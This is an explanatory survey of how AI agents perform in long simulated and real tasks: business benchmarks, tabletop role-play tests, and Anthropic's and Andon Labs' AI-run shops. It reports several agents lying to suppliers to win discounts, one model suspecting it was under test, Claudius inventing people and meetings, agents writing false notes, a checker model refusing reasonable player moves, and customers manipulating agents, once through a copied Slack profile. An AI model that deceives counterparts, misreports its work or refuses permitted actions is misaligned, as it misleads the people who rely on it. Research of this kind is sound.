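Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and in November the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity and a base level of sales, and when a supplier closed or a customer complained, it assumed the event was part of the test. The low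 rank may partly reflect how this model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Some of the high scores involved deceit. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Dishonesty was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Still, a model's balance in this test depends partly on what it can persuade simulated suppliers to accept.

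### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could bring in about $63,000, a figure that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats in its description of the benchmark. Andon Labs calculated this from the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, assuming that a good player could buy it at half price and would need about 60 days to work out from sales data how best to stock the machine. That leaves 302 days at $206 a day.

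GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but its calculation isn't based on a human player's results. The total depends heavily on the assumption that a person could halve the suppliers' prices while also dealing with late deliveries and refunds, and it's unclear whether anyone could. The $844 from the first version is a measured human score, but it comes from one person who played 67 days of an easier game. The $63,000 is better read as a sign that models have plenty of room to improve in the simulation.

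### An online shop with human competitors

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a measured comparison of agents with people over a whole year. Its agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for 50 products. The catalogue held 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, and their actual daily demand over a year.

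The shop keeps no stock. When a customer orders, the agent pays the supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, so an agent may sell a faulty product for days before it learns of the problem. Bad reviews and missed deliveries lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything else it sells. The agent gets two chances to act each day, or 730 in a year.

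The researchers ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in all. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal loop around the shop's own tools. The other, Hermes, adds tools for memory, planning and running code. For comparison, three people without e-commerce experience each ran the shop for a simulated year, spread over five real days. A program with fixed rules also ran the shop. Every day it removed products that had supplier trouble or had not sold for a week, and replaced them using keywords from the market report.

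| Who ran the shop | Final assets, thousand yuan | Orders | Profit margin | Activity in quietest 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |

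The last column is the share of decision windows in which the operator took any action during the least active 30 days of the year. All figures are averages over three runs or three people.

The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, reached 27.3% of the human average, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean. The human sample was also small, with only three people, who used a visual dashboard while the models read text. But the difference in interface is unlikely to explain a gap of almost four to one, and the people were beginners.

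Shi and colleagues traced the agents' poor results to several patterns, most commonly a gradual loss of activity. Under ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of windows in the first quarter and 23% in the last. Some agents also stopped looking for new products and only reacted to trouble with suppliers. In an extreme case, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows.

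Other agents responded badly to information that arrived late. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept selling products after refunds had shown them to be risky. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 replaced such products in the runs the researchers examined. When a risky product was popular, the human participants removed it and looked specifically for a similar one, so that they wouldn't lose its customers.

Agents could also record a mistake in their notes and keep acting on it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was false, because each product in the simulation attracts its own customers, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop. It noticed the error only after day 285 had passed.

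### Startups with payrolls, research and rivals

An agent can succeed at running a vending machine by doing the same few things well every week. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) designed *CEO-BENCH* to test agents on spending that might pay off only months later. Agents run a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and write code to analyse the company's databases. Rivals raise customers' expectations over time, and agents never directly see how satisfied their customers are.

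Explicit rules determine almost everything that happens in the simulation. The researchers chose this design partly because a language model playing a supplier, as in Vending-Bench, can reward an agent for promises that would not work in reality.

Each of the 16 models had three runs, and only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. All three also went bankrupt at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed at around day 190. Four weaker models went bankrupt in every run.

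A program that didn't use a language model beat all the agents, with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best, whereas an agent had to learn the market while running the company. Still, the result shows that consistently following a simple policy was enough to outperform every agent. The researchers put the upper limit at roughly $2.2 billion, but describe this as a loose estimate.

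*YC-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a smaller test of the same kind. The agent starts with $200,000 and spends one simulated year, or hundreds of turns, managing employees, choosing contracts and meeting a growing payroll. Some clients try to cheat it. Of 12 models, each run three times, only three consistently finished with more than the starting capital. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and the open model GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at an eleventh of the running cost.

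Both tests clear the agent's context during the run, so it has to rely on its own notes. In YC-Bench, use of the scratchpad predicted success better than anything else, although stronger models may simply take more notes. Misjudged clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated shop for five separate years, and its results suggest a similar weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

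### Running long and planning long

*MerchantBench* states in its summary that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon". An agent can stay active for a year by repeating a routine, but planning over a year means giving something up now for a later gain and changing course when the evidence changes.

In MerchantBench, a program that followed fixed rules throughout, without planning, earned about 11% of what the people did. Six of the 16 combinations of model and harness did worse, so consistently following those rules would have improved their results.

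GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness had a different problem, which the table suggests was low sales. It acted in nearly every window, kept its shop full and got almost the same result in all three runs, yet it ended with less than a fifth of the human average. It made about 38 yuan per order, compared with 23 for the people, but sold roughly a ninth as much. The people picked products that many more customers wanted, and kept changing them with the seasons. By December their typical product was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue.

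Shi and colleagues describe both kinds of failure as a loss of coherence, "operational" when an agent stops acting and "strategic" when it drifts from its goal or fails to revise a policy that isn't working. The second label is rather broad, because it covers even Claude Opus 4.8, which shrank its shop as a logical response to a false belief about customers that it held for most of a year. Better memory would not have helped, because the agent needed to test the belief, for instance by adding some products and watching whether sales of the others fell.

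CEO-Bench offers further evidence that poor decisions are a problem even when models don't lose track of the business. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days in every run, but even their best runs lost between 63% and 96% of the starting money. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, which leaves much less time to lose track, no model they tested made a profit. This second result is weaker evidence, however, because a new company may not be able to earn back its early spending in 50 days.

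On balance, the main failing of the strongest models shifted from losing coherence in early 2025 to poor strategy in late 2026. Andon Labs reports that the leading models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and stand out by finding good prices. Fable 5.2's small orders and weak bargaining are failures of strategy.

The change is not complete, since most of the models in MerchantBench (July 2026) still became less active during the year. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Hermes, acted in only about four-fifths of windows in the last two months. The published results of MerchantBench and CEO-Bench do not include the GPT-6 models, so the evidence that those models stay coherent comes only from the vending-machine simulation.

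Real customers may be harder to win than simulated ones. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* began letting models invent and run real online businesses. The first five listed on its page had each made zero to four sales and lost $95 to $503.

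## Tabletop role-play: rules, numbers and characters over a session

In the simulated businesses, software kept the accounts, so an agent that lost track of its money could look up the balance. A chatbot running a tabletop role-playing game may have to keep track of the game's numbers itself while telling the players a story.

In Dungeons & Dragons (D&D), the best-known game of this kind, a group of people make up an adventure together. Most play one character each, such as a fighter or a wizard. One person, the *game master*, describes the world, plays the monsters and all the other characters, and decides how the rules apply. Players can attempt anything they can describe. When the outcome is uncertain, someone rolls dice, usually a single 20-sided die, and adds a number for the character's skill.

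Fights follow stricter rules. Every creature has *hit points*, which measure how much damage it can take before it falls, and an *armour class*, the total an attacker must reach to hit it. The creatures take turns in a fixed order, and one full cycle of turns is a round. On its turn, a creature can usually move a limited distance and take one action. Most spells use up a *spell slot*, which the spellcaster gets back only by resting. Whoever runs the game therefore has to keep a correct record of changing facts, which is called *state tracking*.

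### One round of combat

Suppose a wizard and a fighter meet two goblins, each with 7 hit points and an armour class of 15. The wizard has 8 hit points, an armour class of 12 and two spell slots. One goblin is standing next to the wizard.

The wizard goes first and uses a spell slot to cast Magic Missile, which fires three darts that cannot miss. Two darts do 7 damage to the farther goblin and kill it. The third does 4 damage to the nearer one, leaving it with 3 hit points.

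The fighter runs 20 feet to the surviving goblin and swings a sword, adding 5 to the roll. The attack needs a total of 15, so the 20-sided die must show 10 or more, a 55% chance. Any hit would kill the goblin, but the fighter rolls a 6 and misses. The goblin then attacks the wizard, adding 4 to its roll. It needs to roll 8 or more on the die, a 65% chance, and it hits for 5 damage.

Six facts have changed. The first goblin is dead and takes no more turns. The second has 3 hit points. The wizard has 3 hit points and one spell slot, the fighter has moved, and it is the wizard's turn again.

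If the game master forgets to record the first goblin's death and the fighter attacks the body, the fighter gives up a 55% chance of killing the living goblin. That goblin's chance of wounding the wizard then rises from about 29% (0.45 × 0.65) to 65%. Correcting the record later does not restore the wizard's lost hit points, and with only 3 left, the wizard may not survive the next hit. Forgetting the used spell slot would affect play later still, when the wizard casts a spell that the rules no longer allow.

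### Language models in every role

*Setting the DC*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, presents D&D Agents, a simulator in which language models play the game master, the heroes and the monsters. The paper appeared in December 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

A *rules engine*, ordinary software that stores the state of the game and applies the rules, does the arithmetic for the models. The model acting as game master therefore can't simply announce that a goblin has hit someone. According to ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice*, on a monster's turn it has to request the current state, move the monster if necessary, check that nothing blocks the shot, call a function that rolls the attack, apply the damage, review temporary conditions and end the turn. The models playing heroes follow a similar routine, propose moves for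 the game master to carry out and send messages to their teammates.

The 27 scenarios combined three fights from a published adventure with parties of four heroes at low, medium or high power. Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together?* reported that each run lasted ten turns. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which all came out in 2024 and were already old when the study appeared. An open model with 120 billion parameters could not keep track of which character was which and never produced a valid game.

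The researchers graded models on six things: calling the right functions, filling in their arguments correctly, acting their characters well, choosing sensible tactics, keeping track of the state, and avoiding redundant calls. Automated judges gave the scores, which agreed closely with human raters' scores.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most reliable, with GPT-4o close behind and DeepSeek-V3 last. Haiku got the state of the game wrong in 1% of its actions and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.3%. If errors were equally likely at every action, a fight of 50 actions would be error-free about 61% of the time at Haiku's rate and 11% of the time at DeepSeek-V3's.

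Errors became more frequent as the fights went on. *Scientists Forced AI Language Models To Play Dungeons & Dragons* (Felton, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing, "All LLMs exhibit progressive degradation in long-horizon scenarios". *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points* (Petrova, 2026) reports that mistakes about health and position became more common as the history grew longer. Ten turns are a small part of an evening's play, so the decline began early.

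These errors happened even though the engine had the right answer. Some models checked whether an attack was possible, learned that it wasn't, and attacked anyway. Others looked up an enemy's hit points, found that it was dead, and did not switch to a living one.

Haiku did best in the hard fights partly because it used its spells freely. But as Live Science points out, a player in an isolated fight has little reason to save anything for later, so the result is not good evidence that Haiku manages scarce resources well.

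According to UC San Diego's announcement, *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, the models also played against more than 2,000 experienced human players, but it gives no results for the humans. The study therefore ranks the three models only against each other, without a human baseline.

The models also overacted. Goblins shouted things like "shiny man's gonna bleed", paladins made heroic speeches while stepping into the line of fire, and warlocks were melodramatic without much reason. DeepSeek-V3 kept reusing the same few voices, while Haiku changed its vocabulary to suit each character. This exaggeration is almost the opposite of the persona drift that researchers have found in long chats, where models lose their roles. The acting score rewarded speech in character and a variety of voices, so a heroic speech may have raised the score even when it was badly timed.

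### Good stories with wrong numbers

Without a rules engine, the model also has to keep track of the numbers. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with text games built around fictional characters such as Batman. Each game has numerical values, such as how much a character trusts the player, and a list of possible events. An event can begin only under certain conditions and changes some of the values when it ends.

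In every round, the model lists the events, narrates them, offers the player three actions and writes out the updated values. A program checks the events and the values, and GPT-4o grades how interesting the narration is. The main test ran for ten rounds per game.

| Model | Interest of the narration (0 to 1) | Rounds with no error in events or values | Values updated wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 11% | 31% |
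| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 55% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 0.54 | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 69% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.50 | 28% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42 | 16% | 28% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the most interesting stories and had the fewest correct rounds. It made the fewest mistakes about which events could happen, but often failed to update the numbers to reflect those events.

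GPT-4o's preferences account for some of the differences in the second column. When people rated a sample of the games, all eight models in the study scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for first, although one had kept its numbers correct in 11% of rounds and the other in 77%.

A model can narrate a fight well and still get the numbers wrong because it generates text that plausibly follows what came before, and a story can continue plausibly in many ways. "The goblin staggers back, clutching its side" reads well whether the goblin has 3 hit points or should have died a round ago. The hit-point total has only one correct value, and to get it right the model must find the latest figure, perhaps many messages back, apply the right change and write down the result. Readers may not notice a mistake until someone needs the number.

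Telling an interesting story can also conflict with keeping the game correct. When Yu and colleagues raised the randomness of GPT-4o's output, its stories became slightly more interesting, but the share of correct rounds fell from 69% to 64%. Extending the games from 10 to 25 rounds lowered that share by only about 2.5 percentage points, so most of the errors were not due to length. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models keep records.

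### Whether reasoning prompts help

Much of the earlier research used records of human play. *FIREBALL* (2023) contains more than 100,000 actions from D&D games on the chat service Discord, along with the state of the game at the time. Researchers also built assistants that left a human in charge, such as CALYPSO (2023), which helped game masters with dialogue and summaries. *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, by Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, is among the papers that propose using models to stand in for players who miss a session.

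*Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) tested two small models on 4,071 situations from FIREBALL. The models had to choose the current player's action and write it as a command for Avrae, a bot that runs D&D on Discord. Both derive from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but one had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

At least 98% of the commands had the right format. Far fewer named an attack, spell and target that existed in the game:

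| Instructions | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack format, one example, "reason step by step" | 55% | 45% |
| Attack and spell formats, examples, advice to use what the character has, "reason step by step" | 87% | 72% |
| The same without "reason step by step" | 92% | 74% |

The largest gain came from telling the models how to cast spells and where to look for valid choices. Removing the request to reason added a small further gain, although the two printed prompts also differ in a few explanatory words. The reasoning model sometimes relied too heavily on the example in the prompt. For a witch with 18 spells, it followed the example of a longbow attack and chose a dagger attack, whereas the human player had cast a spell.

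The result applies to very small models and to the narrow question of whether a command referred to real things. The test didn't check whether the action was wise, and it doesn't show that reasoning is useless in games. Larger reasoning models have resisted the effect of their own earlier mistakes in other long tasks, such as the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested.

### What a rules engine takes over

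If software stores every fact and allows only legal moves, bad record-keeping can no longer explain a defeat. Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay (2026), in *DungeonBench*, built a test of this kind in July 2026. Before every choice, the engine gives the model the complete state of the fight and a numbered list of legal options, sometimes more than a thousand. The model can look up rules, but all it has to produce is the label of one option. The three simulators divide the work very differently:

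| Job | RPGBench | D&D Agents | DungeonBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the numbers | Model | Engine | Engine |
| Checking what is legal | Model | Engine, when the model calls it | Engine, before every choice |
| Choosing the action | Simulated player, at random | Model | Model |
| Telling the story | Model | Model | Nobody |

Ismayilov and colleagues had five models each play 20 separate fights three times against monsters controlled by a simple program. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 83% of the fights, GPT-5.5 82%, Grok 4.3 72%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 68% each.

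They also tested five "days" of three to five linked fights, in which injuries and used spells carried over and the party could rest only a limited number of times. A party that used a powerful spell to win an easy first fight might not have it for the final monster. Although the models could see which fights were coming, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each completed only two of the five days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (used instead of Opus to save money) and DeepSeek V4 each completed one, and Grok 4.3 completed none.

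The researchers attribute the drop to poor budgeting of resources and poor timing of rests, but much of it would occur even if no fight affected the next. A model that wins 83% of its fights would then win four in a row about 47% of the time, or between two and three days out of five. Each model played each day only once, so the totals aren't enough to show that linking the fights made any model play worse.

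In 25 of the 76 lost single fights, the party was essentially unharmed but had missed its objective, for instance because the enemy reached a tower first. Every model lost one of the linked days in the same way, with the heroes still in good health. The models had all the facts and often fought well, but they neglected the objective. Similarly, the strongest agents in the business simulations now fail more through poor strategy than through forgetting.

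### Deciding when to roll the dice

The engine can't list every legal option in open play, because a player may say anything. Someone has to decide whether an action is risky enough to need a roll, and the engine can roll only when asked.

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on this decision. Call of Cthulhu is a horror game with more investigation than fighting. Each of the 5,376 cases gave the facts of a scene and a player's statement, and the model had to say whether the rules called for a roll. The statements came in four styles. A player might simply try to climb a wall, claim to be an expert climber, argue that the rough bricks make it easy, or announce success without mentioning the danger.

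On average, the models waived 9.3% of the rolls that the rules required, but they demanded a needless roll in fewer than 0.1% of routine cases. They waived 3.6% of required rolls when players made plain statements and 17% when players gave plausible-sounding arguments. GPT-5.4 gave in to 43% of those arguments.

Newer models were not always stricter. GPT-5.4 waived 21% of rolls overall, compared with 17% for GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 waived 8% and Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, under 4%. The averages also depend heavily on which model wrote the cases. The error rate was 17% on cases by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2% on those by GPT-5.4.

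Each case was a single decision with all the facts supplied, so forgetting can't explain these errors. The researchers suspect that models trained to be helpful go along with a player's statement as if it were creative writing. Players may enjoy this, but if a good enough excuse always works, the character's skills and the dice no longer affect what happens.

### Plots, improvisation and enjoyment

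Combat tests leave out much of what a game master does. DungeonBench excludes illusion spells whose effect depends on what a monster believes, because a game master would have to improvise the outcome. It also doesn't test whether a model can remember a plot or entertain players.

*Plot continuity* is the easiest of these to measure. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a test with 100 story worlds based on film synopses. One model narrates for up to 100 turns, another plays a character who can try anything, and a third checks for contradictions. For example, if the story has established that a guard has the only key, the player might claim to have it already. The narrator should respond without letting the claim become true.

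The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in only 42% of cases. Fewer than ten runs reached all the required plot points without a problem. The player model was deliberately disruptive, so a friendly group might have an easier time. The checker can also misjudge ambiguous text.

Remembering a whole campaign is difficult even for a model that only has to read it. *MemGround* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave models the logs of three tabletop games in instalments, with summaries replacing older parts, and then asked questions about the story. GPT-5.2 scored 51.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3. The scores also cover answer format and use of evidence, so they do not measure memory alone.

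Researchers have to ask players whether they enjoyed a game. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated game master that runs complete, short three-room adventures, and reports how nine experienced players found it. Eight found the story coherent or fairly coherent, and six felt at least some attachment to the characters or the world. But only three thought their choices had much effect, only two encountered interesting surprises, and eight noticed strange behaviour.

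This is partly because the harness saved space by giving the model only a plot summary and the last three phases of play, so earlier choices could easily be left out. A second model rejected actions that didn't fit the rules or the story, which made it harder for players to derail the plot but also blocked reasonable ideas. It refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical, and it advised against a female character exploring alone after allowing a male character to do so.

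Berlaimont and colleagues used small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and did not compare them with a human game master, so their survey is weak evidence about what current models could do. None of the studies of stories, rules or combat described here included the GPT-6 models or followed a group of people through a full campaign.

In an informal account on the blog of Xebia, an IT consultancy, a player describes a campaign that Claude ran over many sessions from a published adventure. In the first room of the first session, Claude handed over a character whom the party was supposed to rescue much later, which removed an entire storyline. Later, Claude left out a magic item and gave a minor character a history that was not in the book. The players believed all of it because it sounded right. Around the tenth session, the player converted the book into a cleaner text file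 and discovered that the original import had skipped large parts of it, and that Claude had been inventing material to fill the gaps.

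## What prompts, memory aids and human help contribute

A complete copy of the adventure would have prevented many of Claude's inventions in that campaign, with no change to the model. Most of the results so far similarly don't show how much of a success or failure is due to the model and how much to what people have built around it.

That help takes several forms, and each can fail in its own way:

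| Help | Failure it addresses | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | The agent doesn't know a rule or a goal | A persistent customer talks it out of them |
| Worked examples | The agent uses the wrong format or method | It copies the example where it doesn't fit |
| Notes and reminders | Facts have left the context window | The note is false, or the agent never looks |
| Summaries | The context window is full | They omit a detail that matters later |
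| A second model as checker | The agent misses its own mistakes | The checker has the same blind spots |
| Restricted tools | The agent takes a costly or illegal action | They also block useful actions |
| Human rescue | Anything the other aids miss | It hides how often the agent would have failed |

### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop for staff at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase of the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs.

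Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, partly because Claudius set prices without enough information. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came when it bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid.

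Claudius also made mistakes when it had the information it needed or could have looked it up. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius could have found the price with its search tool, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. Another employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius acknowledged the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

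It also began to write as if it were a person. On 31 March it invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never happened, where security supposedly told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work. Nobody knows what caused the episode, but the false note seems to have helped end it.

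Anthropic thought many of the errors came from poor prompts and tools, and that better ones would fix them. It also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

### What changed in the second phase

By December 2025 the business had grown to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this second phase, lists many changes made along the way. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. The agent got new instructions, a database of customers and orders, a web browser and a tool for setting itself reminders. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering an item, which reduced the risk that the customer would back out.

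One of the most useful changes was a procedure in the prompt that made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Adding a second agent as a manager was less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it tended to miss the same things. A third agent, which only designed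 and ordered branded merchandise, was more successful, perhaps because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The shop still needed people to catch its mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested a machine of their own talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

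### How much the newer model explains

Comparing the two phases doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model, because Anthropic kept changing the harness throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that a newer model was not enough. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, so on paper the shop owed him about $49,000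 of goods and had received no money.

Those errors resemble the ones with the tungsten cubes, and a model newer than Sonnet 3.7 made them. The later improvement must therefore have come from Sonnet 4.5, the added tools and procedures, calmer customers or some combination. Anthropic judged that enforced procedures were among the most effective changes, which supports the second explanation, but the people who made that judgement were changing several things at once.

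Human checks also hid some of the agents' mistakes in running the vending machines, whose accounts would otherwise have looked much worse. Staff had to approve purchases, and a reviewer stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms to a snack business. People also copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent had little chance of detecting the fraud because the harness showed it only users' names, and the purchase failed only because a person had to confirm it.

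Andon Labs found that simply reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether a plan was feasible counteracted the pressure from customers. The agent did not work out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue until a customer questioned the happy hour. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

### Larger shops, with staff

Vending machines have since become much easier for agents. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said he did not think humans could do much better at running one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He added that agents do worse as an operation gets more complicated. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* had just tested this by sending an agent many requests at once for items needed at a conference. It lost track of several orders and bought everything in a rush the night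 before. Keeping notes didn't prevent these problems, because the agent had recorded that it had obtained things it hadn't.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September about $60,000 of the money was left.

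An AI agent may need a person to tell it to search its own memory. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, although the policy remained in storage. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

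Outsiders can't easily tell who runs the shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a "Board" when it gets stuck. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests, such as one to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. If staff disregard bad instructions, the shop's results make the agent look more capable than it is.

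The company's café in Stockholm opened the same month, managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its budget of over $21,000 remained, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money spent had gone on one-off costs.

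Mona, an AI agent running a café, made some odd purchases, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested Mona forgot earlier orders once they left its context window. If so, including a running list of orders in every prompt should stop the agent from buying the same thing twice. The list would not have prevented some other mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the baristas warned that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly.

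Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 at the café. In a 2026 talk, Andon Labs' Petersson said that the new model seemed to be doing better. Gemini had accepted a request for a 99% discount, whereas GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. But Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks of launch publicity, so the two models faced different customers. GPT-5.5 also made mistakes. It concluded that the café's opening hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, although the café could not have sold anything while it was closed.

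The change of model did not make the café profitable. In November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the agent's running costs equalled or exceeded revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

The harness's contribution is easier to see in video games, because every player has the same rules and the same ending. In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games from 1996, the player explores a large map, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before a final championship.

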